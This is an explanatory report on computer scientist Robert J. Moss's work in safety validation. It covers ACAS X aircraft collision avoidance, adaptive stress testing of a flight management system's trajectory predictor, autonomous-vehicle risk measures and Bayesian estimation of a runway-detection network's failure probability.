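# Robert J. Moss: career and work in safety validation

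## Who is Robert J. Moss, and what did he do in aviation safety?

Robert J. Moss is a computer scientist who works on safety validation, which means checking, before and during use, whether a system is safe in the conditions it will operate in. He is co-founder and chief executive of Valgo, which estimates risk for insurers of autonomous vehicles and robots.

### The basic ideas

One encounter between two aircraft illustrates the terms used throughout his work. An airliner is flying level while a second airliner climbs towards it. The second is supposed to level off 1,000 feet below the first, and their paths will cross in forty seconds. A computer on board the first aircraft can tell the pilots to climb or descend, or give no advice. Giving no advice is dangerous if the second aircraft keeps climbing. But most aircraft in this position level off, and pilots who get an alarm every time will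 learn to ignore it.

Anyone validating a computer that gives advice to keep aircraft apart wants to know how often this system under test will fail. Testers can often feed in aircraft tracks and read the advice but cannot see the code, which makes the computer a black-box system. In his master's thesis, *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), Moss chose to treat systems this way because the same methods then work on existing software without access to its code.

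Monte Carlo testing means simulating many encounters with randomly drawn speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres, and counting the failures. Aviation engineers count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Rare failures require a very large number of simulations. If the true rate is one in a billion, a billion simulations produce one failure on average, and estimating the rate to within about 10% takes roughly a hundred billion. Moss warned that with fewer runs, a simple random search may estimate the probability of failure as zero.

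The computer's choice of advice can be modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), a series of decisions in which each action leads to a new state with some probability and earns a reward. In the example, the state includes the altitude difference and the time left, the actions are "climb", "descend" and "no advice", and the rewards are mostly penalties, very large for a collision and small for disturbing the pilots. The probabilities cover uncertainty about the next forty seconds, such as whether the second aircraft will level off. The current state is also uncertain, because altitude reports are rounded to the nearest 25 or 100 feet and bearings are noisy. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds this second kind of uncertainty. The decision-maker cannot see the true state, so it acts on a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in.

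### Career

Moss graduated magna cum laude from Wentworth Institute of Technology in Boston in 2014, according to his own *Publications* list. As an undergraduate he worked with the physicist James G. O'Brien on software that fits theories of gravity to the measured rotation of galaxies, and they continued to publish together until 2018.

By then he was already working at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research centre in Massachusetts. In May 2021 he thanked his adviser, Mykel Kochenderfer, for guidance "over the past decade" and for their time together at Lincoln. Kochenderfer joined Stanford's faculty in 2013, so Moss must have started at the laboratory by that year, while still a student. Taken literally, "the past decade" would date the start of Kochenderfer's guidance to 2011. Moss's last Lincoln papers date from 2019 and his first Stanford coursework from 2020, which fits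 a stay of about seven years. He was an associate staff member at the laboratory, according to *Robert Moss* (2025), a speaker biography from JuliaCon, the annual conference of the Julia programming language.

Moss earned a master's degree in computer science from Stanford in 2021, winning the department's prize for the best master's thesis, and a PhD there in 2025. During his studies, he worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, stress-testing the decision-making software of VIPER, a rover designed to look for water on the Moon. He also worked for Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft, where he estimated how often a neural network that detects runways would fail.

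A few of Moss's collaborators appear throughout this report. Kochenderfer directs the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory, and his early work at Lincoln led to the ACAS X programme, according to the TomKat Center's *Mykel Kochenderfer*. Ritchie Lee of NASA Ames developed adaptive stress testing, a method of searching for a system's most likely failures, which Moss later extended. Anthony Corso was first author of a 2021 survey of black-box safety validation that Moss co-wrote, and he also co-wrote Moss's main planning papers. Jef Caers, a Stanford geoscientist, worked with Moss on planning for mineral exploration. Sydney Katz and Moss co-wrote a textbook on validation and a 2025 review of aircraft collision avoidance.

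### How ACAS X chooses its advice

ACAS X is a family of aircraft collision avoidance systems: Xa for airliners, Xu for large drones and sXu for small ones. Its predecessor, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), became compulsory on large aircraft in the United States after collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986. TCAS uses rules to choose a manoeuvre. It extends both flight paths in straight lines, and if they pass too close, it projects a standard climb and descent, assuming the pilot takes five seconds to react. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest manoeuvre that keeps the aircraft far enough apart.

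TCAS works well most of the time. In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that it cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carries it, and about 62 when both do and both crews respond. It works badly when people don't act as it assumes. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, TCAS told one crew to climb, but they followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. The other crew obeyed TCAS and also descended. Reversing the TCAS instructions would have saved them, but the system's rules did not allow it. Engineers later fixed that case, but the rules interact so much that any change can affect the collision risk and the number of alarms in ways that are hard to predict.

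ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of numbers that a computer works out in advance. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, set out the method. For vertical advice, the state of the MDP has five parts: the altitude difference, the climb or descent rate of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the two lose horizontal separation. Squeezing all the horizontal geometry into that one time keeps the table small enough to compute. The calculation, called dynamic programming, starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards one step at a time. The value of taking action a in state s is

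Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

where R is the immediate reward, T is the probability of moving to the next state s′, the sum runs over all next states, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. With up to 10 million states the whole job took about ten minutes on a desktop computer of the time and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

In flight the aircraft's position is uncertain, so the system weights the stored values by its belief b and picks the action with the largest Σ b(s) · Q(s, a). This shortcut for solving the POMDP treats the uncertainty as though it would vanish after the next step, so it needs only table lookups, once a second. When choosing an action, the software also adds penalties, for instance to rule out descents close to the ground or a manoeuvre that conflicts with what the other aircraft has announced.

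The table produced some behaviour that nobody had written into it. When an intruder is at nearly the same altitude and there is still time, the best action is often to wait until it is clear which aircraft will end up higher. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that this surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. In their simulations, ACAS X reduced collision risk by 47% compared with TCAS and gave 78% fewer alerts in encounters like the one above, where an aircraft levels off 1,000 feet away. It did worse on approaches to parallel runways, giving 2,783 more advisories than TCAS, because the model behind the table did not include that procedure. These were early results from the system's own designers, and years of tuning followed.

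Moss worked on how the team wrote down the ACAS X system, on a model of how pilots respond, and on tuning and testing. The core method was not his, as it was in print three years before his first publication on ACAS X. The laboratory gave its 2015–2016 award for the system to the whole team. He also built a tool that used near-collision encounters from American and European airspace to tune the system's traffic alerts, the milder warnings that tell pilots to look out for another aircraft. In a side project at Lincoln, he and several co-authors used related planning methods to build a wildfire simulator and decision aid, meant to help commanders place water-carrying aircraft and ground crews.

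### A specification that runs

Lincoln designed ACAS X, but avionics companies build the units from a written specification. For TCAS, that specification used pseudocode, an informal notation that resembles a program but does not run. Its writers used two different styles, and when readers found gaps, the writers added state charts and explanatory notes, so the same rules existed in several versions. In *Using Julia as a Specification Language for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Moss (2015) told the Julia conference that the historic process was "costly and error prone".

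His alternative was to write the specification in Julia, a technical computing language with syntax close to mathematical notation, so that the published algorithm is also a working program. An engineer at a manufacturer can run any line of it and compare the output with that of the company's own version. The laboratory can run the same code in its simulations, which tests the specification itself rather than a separate implementation of it.

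Moss also developed the tool that turns the code into an algorithm design description of more than 700 pages, which the team can regenerate whenever the code changes. Engineers write their explanations as comments in the Julia files. The tool sets those comments as prose above the algorithm they describe and typesets the code below with numbered lines. Wherever one function calls another, it inserts a link and a page number. It also traces which quantities feed into which calculations and draws flow charts from the results.

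An executable specification is useful for testing only if it runs fast enough. In a benchmark Moss reported, one million simulated encounters on 512 processor cores took 23 minutes in C++, a language known for speed, and 34 minutes in compiled Julia. Taking about 50% longer is tolerable for a specification that people can also read. Other groups on the programme built on the same code. One, at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, used Julia to compare the ACAS X table with a formal safety proof at some 650 billion decision points.

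It is less clear how much money this saved or how many errors it prevented. JuliaHub, a company that sells Julia products, credits the language with a dramatic reduction in cost and time to market, but in his slides Moss said only that he expected savings, and neither source gives a measurement. The better evidence is that the practice lasted. The international performance standard for ACAS X gives its logic in Julia code, while the TCAS standard uses pseudocode. According to the conference biography, Moss led that change. He had help, and in his slides he thanks 25 members of the ACAS X team by name, along with two of Julia's developers.

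### Do pilots obey?

Simulating a collision avoidance system requires a model of the pilot as well as the aircraft. The usual models gave every pilot the same probability of complying with a resolution advisory, the instruction to climb or descend, regardless of the situation. In *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, Londner and Moss (2018) made that probability depend on the encounter.

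Their data came from a network of radars, most of them near large American airports, which had recorded more than 700,000 TCAS advisories since 2008. They kept 80,955 encounters in which the first advisory was a plain "climb" or "descend". They counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, although TCAS specifies 1,500 feet per minute. They fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables pointing to it. In the fitted network, five variables directly influenced compliance. The two with the most influence were whether the advisory reversed the aircraft's current climb or descent and whether the aircraft were approaching parallel runways. The others were whether the advisory was to climb or descend, the horizontal distance between the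 aircraft, and the aircraft's vertical speed.

| Encounters | Share of the data | Pilots complied |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 56% |
| "Descend" advisories | 36.5% | 77% |
| "Climb" advisories | 63.5% | 44% |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 32% | 45% |
| Advisory reverses the current climb or descent | 35.2% | 29% |
| Such a reversal on a parallel approach | 15.7% | 7% |

The bottom row is less alarming than it looks. Pilots on a parallel approach have to abandon the landing to obey a "climb", and they can often see the other aircraft flying safely alongside. American crews may disregard an advisory when they have the traffic in sight or think that complying would be unsafe. Some of the highest compliance figures are also questionable. An aircraft already descending at 500 feet per minute counts as obeying "descend" even if its pilot does nothing, and Londner and Moss suspected that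 their definition of compliance explained its link with vertical speed.

The network predicted pilots' behaviour better than any fixed rate could. Its typical error was 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.50 for always guessing 56%, although Londner and Moss measured this on the same encounters they used to build it. They then ran both kinds of model through 3,976,080 simulated encounters, chosen to include many in which only an advisory could prevent a near collision. They set the fixed rate equal to the network's average, so the models differed only in which encounters involved non-compliance. The fixed-rate model gave a lower collision risk. Real pilots disobey advisories more often in some situations than in others, and a safety estimate that ignores this can be too optimistic. Londner was first author, and the paper does not list each man's contributions.

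### Simulation at scale, and drones that respond by themselves

By his own account, Moss used Lincoln's supercomputers to validate ACAS Xa and Xu on billions of realistic trajectories, in support of certification by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Testing for rare failures requires simulation on that scale. He also wrote a tool that generated documents of the safety and operational results. In *A Parallel Simulation Approach to ACAS X Development*, Gjersvik (2019) presented a paper co-written with Moss on simulating the module that tracks nearby aircraft. Spreading the work over the laboratory's cluster made the simulations 33 times faster from end to end, so the team could test each candidate version on far more encounters and get more reliable performance statistics.

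Moss reports that his work on ACAS Xu, the version for large drones, had a more direct effect on policy. Many drones climb and turn less sharply than an airliner, so Xu uses lower climb and descent rates and compensates by advising turns. Moss analysed how safe the system remained under various limits on vertical speed and turn rate. He writes that this analysis led the FAA to require every drone carrying ACAS Xu to respond to its advisories automatically, without waiting for a remote pilot. The claim about the FAA's reasons relies on his own account, but it is consistent with the pilot study, since an automatic response removes the dependence on pilots' responses, which Londner and Moss had found so unreliable. The 2019 paper describing ACAS Xu has five authors, with Michael Owen first and Moss third.

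### How regulators came to accept it

The 2025 review describes how such a system gets from a laboratory into cockpits. It is an insiders' history, because several people who built TCAS and ACAS X helped write it and the FAA funded the work.

Repeated rounds of simulation and adjustments to the logic came first and took 15 months in all. Flight tests then checked the simulations against reality. The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in two campaigns, which exposed performance problems and showed what pilots thought of the alerts. A nine-month evaluation in unscripted traffic across the United States then showed that the traffic alerts and the tracking software still needed changes.

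The designers reported regularly to committees of two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, where regulators, manufacturers, airlines, and pilots' and controllers' unions have a say. Outside groups ran their own evaluations. Once the committees agreed on a performance standard, the FAA issued an order telling manufacturers how to comply with it, but each manufacturer must still show that its unit is safe on a particular type of aircraft. Since the Überlingen collision showed the danger of conflicting instructions, pilots and controllers have matching procedures that give an advisory priority over a controller's instruction.

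Some design choices made ACAS Xa easier to accept. It gives pilots the same vertical advisories as TCAS and coordinates with other aircraft in the same way, so both systems can operate in the same airspace. The optimised part is a fixed table, which regulators can certify once and manufacturers can update by loading a new file. Katz and colleagues consider the move from written rules to an optimised table a significant step towards regulators accepting more complex decision-making systems.

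Airliners now collide about once in 650 million flight hours, but small private aircraft in the United States still collide about 160 times as often, partly because few of them carry collision avoidance equipment. In January 2025 a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C. TCAS performed as designed, and the review cites the collision as evidence of the need for ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters. Validation is also harder for new kinds of aircraft. A simulation is only as good as its model of how aircraft behave, and for air taxis there may be too little flight data to build one, so experts have to estimate the numbers using their judgement.

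Machine learning is the least settled problem. Some researchers have compressed the ACAS X tables into neural networks, which use much less memory, and others have trained networks to give advice without computing a table. Random simulation can estimate how often such a network fails, but it cannot guarantee that the network never gives a particular kind of bad advice. Formal verification can prove some of these guarantees under stated assumptions, such as that the network always advises climbing when both aircraft are flying level and the intruder is below. Katz and colleagues expect that certifying these systems will require new regulatory processes that consider the whole setting in which the network operates.

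## How does he search for likely failures in systems he cannot look inside?

In random simulation, nearly all runs produce encounters in which nothing goes wrong. Adaptive stress testing (AST) uses the results of earlier runs to choose what to try next, and it searches for the most likely failures. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 with tests of ACAS X, and Moss later adapted it to a kind of software that the original version did not suit.

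### Adaptive stress testing

A simulator contains the system under test and its surroundings. In the encounter between two airliners, the surroundings include how fast the second aircraft climbs, the errors in its altitude reports and how quickly the pilots respond. In AST, these are called disturbances. Monte Carlo testing draws them at random from a probability model, while AST trains a program to choose disturbances that make the system fail.

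This turns the search into an MDP, like ACAS X's choice of advice, but the aim is to find collisions rather than avoid them. The state is the state of the simulation, the actions are disturbances, and the reward is highest for a likely collision. Reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards by trial and error, then improves the choice of disturbances over many runs.

Finding any failure at all is often too easy to be useful. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment. A search can always produce that crash, and no driver could avoid it. Engineers learn more from a crash that ordinary traffic might cause.

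The standard reward accounts for both failure and likelihood. A run that ends in failure earns a fixed amount, usually zero. A run that ends safely loses its miss distance, a measure of how far it was from failing, so a near miss loses less than an uneventful run. Every step before the end earns the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance chosen at that step.

Reinforcement learning maximises the sum of the rewards, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities:

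log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ = log(p₁ × p₂ × p₃)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two failures each take three steps. One needs three unusual disturbances, each with a probability of 0.1. The other needs two ordinary disturbances, each with a probability of 0.9, and a very rare one with a probability of 0.0001. The first sequence has a probability of 0.001, and the logarithms of its three probabilities add up to −6.9. The second has a probability of 0.000081 and a total of −9.4. The program ranks the first higher because it is about twelve times as likely. Lee and colleagues note that the penalty for ending safely must be large enough, or the program may return a likely run in which nothing fails.

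The ACAS X prototype being tested was a compiled program whose internal state was hidden. The search therefore chose random seeds, the numbers that determine what a computer's random number generator will produce. The same sequence of seeds always recreates the same encounter, so the search can return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds up to that point. Although the system under test can be a black box, the simulator around it must still report how probable each disturbance was.

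To choose the seeds, Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in programs that play Go. The tree starts at the beginning of the encounter and each branch is a seed. The search follows branches from the start, adds a new one, finishes the run with random seeds and passes the score back up the branches it used. At each fork it picks the branch a with the largest value of

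Q(s, a) + c · √(log N(s) / N(s, a))

where Q is the branch's average score so far, N(s) is the number of visits to the fork, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has taken that branch, and c sets how much it explores. Branches that have scored well or that it has rarely tried come out highest. Since there are far too many seeds to try them all, the search adds branches at a fork only gradually, as visits accumulate.

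Lee and colleagues ran this on encounters with two and three aircraft and reported the near mid-air collisions they found to the ACAS X development team. They also built a version that runs two simulators side by side and looks for encounters in which ACAS X fails but TCAS does not.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, call the method "not a silver bullet". It needs accurate models of everyone and everything in the scenario, because it uses them to estimate how likely each failure is. It can also settle on one failure and miss a more likely one. Even finding the most likely failure reveals little about the total risk, because thousands of less likely failures can together be more probable.

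### Testing a flight computer

An airliner's flight management system plans the route and guides the autopilot. Its trajectory predictor uses a list of waypoints and the winds to calculate the exact path to fly. The predictor needs the complete flight plan before it returns anything, so a search that relies on feedback at every step gets none until the end. Running the predictor on partial plans would provide some feedback but would be far too slow.

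In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), Moss, Lee and colleagues treated each waypoint as a step but ran the trajectory predictor only once, when the flight plan was complete. The software they tested was a commercial system still in development. Some of the co-authors worked at GE Aviation, which supported the study.

They looked for errors in turns. The predictor describes each turn as an arc of a circle and gives the arc's length, which should equal the circle's radius multiplied by the angle turned. They counted a difference of more than 10 feet as a failure. In his thesis, Moss says he also tried three other kinds of error, such as gaps between one segment of the path and the next, but found them inadequate.

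The miss distance d came from the largest difference anywhere on the path:

d = 100 × log(10 feet / largest difference)

The value of d is zero when the difference is exactly 10 feet, positive when it is smaller, and negative when it is larger, so d also measures how severe a failure is. A difference of 1,000 feet gives about −461. The factor of 100 keeps d on roughly the same scale as log p, so that neither dominates the other.

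Moss then changed the reward so that it is given only at the end of a run and depends on severity as well as likelihood, p, which is the probability of the whole set of waypoints and winds.

| Point in the run | Standard reward | Moss's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the end | log p for that step | 0 |
| Ends in failure | A constant, usually 0 | (log p − d) × 100 |
| Ends safely | −d | log p − d |

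Three runs with invented numbers show how it works:

| Invented run | log p | d | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe and fairly likely failure | −250 | −700 | (−250 + 700) × 100 = 45,000 |
| Mild and very unlikely failure | −600 | −50 | (−600 + 50) × 100 = −55,000 |
| Safe run | −250 | 400 | −250 − 400 = −650 |

The severe failure scores far above the safe run, as intended, but the mild one scores far below it because multiplying by 100, which is meant as a bonus, makes a negative score worse. With a log p of −300, a failure earns a positive reward only if the turn is wrong by more than about 200 feet. The search may therefore avoid small, improbable errors even though they count as failures. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that this reward may not suit every problem. The reward probably did little harm in their test, where most of the failures the search found were severe.

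They also changed the tree search to run the predictor only at the end of each random completion and to reuse the best choice found so far halfway through. This reuse helped the search find failures sooner. Moss released the code in the open-source package POMDPStressTesting.jl.

### What the search found

The test used 12-step flights from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The simulator drew the direction and distance to each new waypoint from bell curves, with an average distance of 50 nautical miles. An aviation expert set the waypoint figures, and the wind figures came from weather records.

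Moss and colleagues compared AST with three other ways of choosing flight plans, allowing each 5,000 runs of the predictor. The first was Monte Carlo testing. The second was the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of plans, keeps the best ones and shifts its probability distribution towards them before drawing again. The third was sampling published routes from a navigational database, which the developers already used to look for failures.

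| Method | Failures in 5,000 runs | First failure | Average d | Lowest d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published routes | 0 | None | 560 | 411 |
| Monte Carlo testing | 5 | Run 128 | 407 | −1,128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | Run 249 | 626 | −1,077 |
| AST | 4,394 | Run 61 | −923 | −1,148 |

AST produced a failure in about 88% of its runs, compared with 0.1% for Monte Carlo testing. Moss and colleagues report that AST's failures were about ten times as likely as those from Monte Carlo testing, but that figure is rough because their printed formula does not match their reported numbers. The cross-entropy method's failures were extremely improbable. The team had started it with waypoints about one nautical mile apart to encourage errors, and the simulator's own distribution very rarely produces a string of such short legs.

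Many of the 4,394 failures involved two identical waypoints in a row, and some differed only slightly from each other, so the total doesn't tell us how many separate weaknesses the software had. For about the first 500 runs, AST behaved much like random search because the miss distance was a poor guide to which plans were close to failing. After that, it kept returning to failures it had already found and looking for likelier versions of them. The high count is evidence that the search can exploit a weakness once it has found one.

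Some of the failures that only AST found were less obvious. In one, two waypoints lay 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn ran about three nautical miles past the point where it should have ended. Moss writes in his thesis that whether duplicate waypoints caused an error depended on the waypoints around them. A programmer could easily miss a fault like that. The team gave the engineers a set of failing flight plans as files they could replay.

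It is harder to say whether these errors would matter in service. None of the published routes the team sampled came close to failing, and the worst was off by about two inches by the formula for d. The danger therefore depends on how often real flight plans contain waypoints extremely close together, and the simulator's bell curves do not show how often that happens. The errors might also do no harm, because other parts of the flight management system process the path before the aircraft flies it. Moss and colleagues say judging the effect on flight operations would require running each failure through a simulation of the full system.

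More recent methods are designed to avoid finding the same failure repeatedly. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) use easy-to-run tests on a stand-in to choose which scenarios to run on the target system, favouring failures that are both likely and different from one another. In tasks including driving and robot manipulation, their method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods.

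### Two other methods from his thesis

The cross-entropy method learns only from the best results in each batch. When each simulation is slow and the tester can run only a few, the method may settle on a poor answer. In his thesis, Moss instead fitted a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation of the simulation, to all the results. In each round, the search tries ten times as many points on the surrogate as on the real system and uses both sets of results to decide where to look next.

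Moss tested the surrogate version against the ordinary method on an artificial landscape with 48 false low points and one true lowest point. When both started far from the lowest point and had 100 real evaluations, the ordinary method finished 139 units away on average and the surrogate version 18. The surrogate version took about 12 seconds and the ordinary method a twentieth of a second, so the surrogate is worth using only when the real system is slow to run. Moss had expected that using more of the evaluations early would help, but spreading them evenly worked better.

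A mathematical function is much easier to approximate than the behavior of an aircraft or a car, and a poor surrogate (the approximate model that guides the search) can misdirect the search. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) describes a search that corrects its surrogate as real results come in, but a bad starting surrogate can still slow it down.

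Moss's other method is for systems that developers check against a large, fixed set of examples. He tested it on a small neural network that reads handwritten digits with about 93% accuracy. He compressed each image into 64 numbers, then used images whose results he already knew to train a second network to predict which others the first would misread. The first network had misread 24% of the images the second network flagged, compared with 6% of images picked at random.

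But the digit reader misread 677 of the 10,000 test images, and the second network picked out 153 of those and missed 524, about three-quarters. The method is a quick way to collect examples of mistakes when each test is expensive, but it would be a bad way to decide that the remaining images are safe to skip.

### Other ways to search, and when to stop

AST is one of many methods for testing black-box systems. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020; journal version 2021), reviews methods for testing software that controls physical machines. The survey sorts these methods into four families and distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

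| Family | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | Adjusts all of a run's disturbances together to make the result less safe | Needs only a safety score from the simulator | The number of possibilities grows exponentially with the length of the run |
| Path planning | Builds a tree of situations leading from the start towards a failure | Reuses parts of earlier runs | Usually needs the simulator's state and exact replay |
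| Reinforcement learning | Learns which disturbance to choose in each situation | Copes with long runs and with randomness outside its control | Can need many runs and careful training |
| Importance sampling | Makes failures artificially common, then corrects for this | Can estimate the failure probability | A badly chosen distribution makes the estimate unreliable |

The survey classifies AST as a method for finding the most likely failure. The best method depends on what the tester wants to know and whether the tester can see the simulator's state. Optimisation may be the practical choice when the state is hidden, but planning or reinforcement learning can use the state, when it is available, to search more efficiently.

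A search with any of these methods may find nothing simply because it looked in the wrong places. Formal verification avoids this problem but often cannot handle large systems. A long series of Monte Carlo runs without a failure at least puts a statistical limit on how common failures can be. An AST search that finds no failures gives no such limit, because it does not choose its runs at random. Corso and colleagues describe measures of how thoroughly a set of tests covers the possible disturbances or situations, which can help a tester decide when to stop.

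A recent maritime use of AST shows how much the results depend on the search method. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested a ship's collision avoidance system by letting a learning program steer two other ships. The best of their three programs caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic situations. In two of the situations they examined, none of the programs could cause a collision because the other ships were too slow or too badly placed to reach the tested ship. In another, two programs found a collision and the third did not. Someone who had run only the third program could not have told that situation from the two in which a collision was out of reach.

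They then changed the system under test so that it avoided other ships by turning left instead of right. The same program now caused collisions in only 19 of the 100 situations. After more training on both versions, it caused collisions in 55. A search trained on one version of a system can badly underestimate the failures in the next, so engineers need to retrain it when the software changes. The search also favors smooth courses for the other ships, but smoothness is only a rough measure of how likely their movements would be in real traffic.

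Moss has also worked on other kinds of AI system, and his *Publications* list includes a 2024 paper on finding failures in language models.

Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, developers test whether a program meets its written requirements. Those tests can miss a failure that nobody thought to write a requirement about, such as a bad turn caused by two waypoints 486 feet apart. Moss presents AST as a complement to certification tests, not a replacement, for use while engineers can still change the design. In 2021 he wrote that the flight management system's developers were already using it that way. He thought the next step was to work out how much risk the failures posed, which would mean estimating how failures are distributed and not just finding the most likely one.

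## How did he move from finding failures to measuring and limiting risk?

At the end of his master's thesis, Moss wrote that methods for assessing risk would "close the loop on the full safety validation problem" and help answer the question "how safe is the system?" He had already spent several months working on such methods.

### Risk measures from finance

Between September 2020 and June 2021, researchers from three Stanford laboratories worked on measuring the risk of self-driving cars in a project sponsored by the insurer Allstate. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (2021) describes the resulting framework. Moss, who says he led the framework's development, wrote the paper with Shubh Gupta, Robert Dyro and Karen Leung. The advisers included Kochenderfer and three people from Allstate. Insurance later became Moss's business through Valgo, which estimates losses from simulations.

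The framework borrows its risk measures from finance. An investor's average loss can be small even if a few outcomes would be ruinous, so analysts also look at the worst cases. They choose a risk tolerance α, such as 0.2. The value at risk is the loss that only the worst 20% of outcomes exceed, and the conditional value at risk is the average loss within that worst 20%. For a car, the loss could be the severity of a crash.

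Suppose, with invented numbers, that seven of ten simulated drives cost nothing and the other three cost 1, 2 and 4. The value at risk is 1, because two of the ten drives cost more than that. The conditional value at risk is 3, the average of 2 and 4. If the worst drive cost 40 instead of 4, the value at risk would still be 1, but the conditional value at risk would rise to 21. An insurer has to pay for that drive, so it needs a measure that reflects its cost.

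The example in Julia Packages' *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment Framework* puts a simple driver model into a merging scenario. It uses adaptive stress testing to look for likely crashes, then calculates the risk measures with α set to 0.2. The team also demonstrated the framework in CARLA, a more realistic three-dimensional driving simulator, where they varied the weather and used scenarios based on a US government list of situations that lead to crashes. These demonstrations show how to calculate the risk, but results from such a simple driver model are weak evidence about any car on the road.

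A search designed to find crashes produces far more of them than ordinary driving does, so averaging its results overstates the risk unless each run is weighted by how likely it would be in real traffic. Moss's next validation method uses a correction of this kind.

### Estimating a failure probability

Monte Carlo testing avoids the problem by drawing conditions at the rate they occur in service, but it is expensive. If a system fails with probability p and the tester runs n simulations, the typical relative error of the estimate is

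relative error ≈ 1 / √(n · p)

For a failure that happens once in a million runs, an error of 10% requires n · p to be 100, or 100 million runs. At one second each, they would take a single computer more than three years.

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues tried to get a good estimate of a system's failure probability from about a thousand runs. Their method needs only a record of whether the system failed on each run. Many earlier methods need a score showing how close the system came to failing, which an image-recognition network may not provide.

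The method fits a surrogate model, called a Gaussian process, to the results so far. This statistical model assumes that similar conditions tend to give similar results. For any untested conditions, it predicts the probability of failure and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The uncertainty is small near earlier tests and grows with distance from them.

In each round, the method uses the surrogate to choose three new simulations:

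- **Exploration:** one simulation goes where the surrogate is most uncertain, in case there is a group of failures that nobody has found.
- **Boundary refinement:** one goes to the predicted edge of a failure region. If the surrogate's predicted probability is f̂, the product f̂ · (1 − f̂) is largest when f̂ is 0.5, so a high value marks the edge.
- **Failure sampling:** one is a random draw from the conditions expected in service, restricted to those where the surrogate predicts failure.

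At first, exploration and boundary refinement favour conditions that are common in service. This preference fades with each round, so the search eventually reaches rare conditions too. At the end of each round, the method refits the surrogate to all the results.

These tests contain far too many failures to represent normal use, and importance sampling corrects for that:

P(failure) ≈ (1/n) · Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · f(xᵢ)

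Here xᵢ is the set of conditions in test i, and f(xᵢ) is 1 if the system failed and 0 if it did not. The probability of meeting those conditions in service is p(xᵢ), and the probability of the tester choosing them is q(xᵢ). Suppose that one in 1,000 runway approaches is very steep, but half of the tests use steep approaches. Each steep test gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. If the system fails in a fifth of the steep tests and in no others, 10% of all tests fail, but the estimated failure probability is 0.02%.

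For systems that always give the same result under the same conditions, Moss and his co-authors apply this idea to the surrogate, which takes so little computation that they can evaluate it everywhere. With two variables, they lay a grid of 500 by 500 points over the possible conditions. They add up the probabilities of the points where the surrogate predicts failure and divide by the total for all 250,000 points. The real simulations affect the estimate only through the surrogate. For systems with random behaviour, they weight the results of the real simulations directly.

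### The runway detector

Xwing funded the study, and two of its executives were co-authors. The study tested a prototype neural network that finds a runway in images from an aircraft's front camera, to help work out the aircraft's position during an automatic landing. A failure meant the network missed the runway.

The team generated images in the flight simulator X-Plane, varying the approach angle from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. They assumed that approach angles in real flights follow a bell curve centred on 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and they gave more weight to short distances, where detection matters most.

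The detector failed in 571 of 999 simulations. After weighting, Moss and colleagues estimated a failure probability of 0.0058, or about one in 170, and the estimate settled after just over 400 runs. Monte Carlo testing would have produced about six failures in 999 runs. By the formula above, it would have needed about 17,000 runs to reduce the error to 10%.

Nobody knows the detector's true failure probability, so this test can't show how accurate the estimate was. To check accuracy, the team used three artificial problems with known answers. They compared their way of choosing tests with four methods that spread tests out without using earlier results. Each method chose 999 tests and used the same kind of surrogate.

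| How the tests were chosen | Error, problem modelled on the runway detector | Error, two square failure regions | Error, three curved failure regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | 26% | 17% | 4.9% |
| Latin hypercube (evenly spread random points) | 45% | 24% | 10% |
| Sobol sequence (evenly spread fixed points) | 51% | 27% | 0.8% |
| Regular grid | 58% | 26% | 0.3% |
| Bayesian safety validation | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

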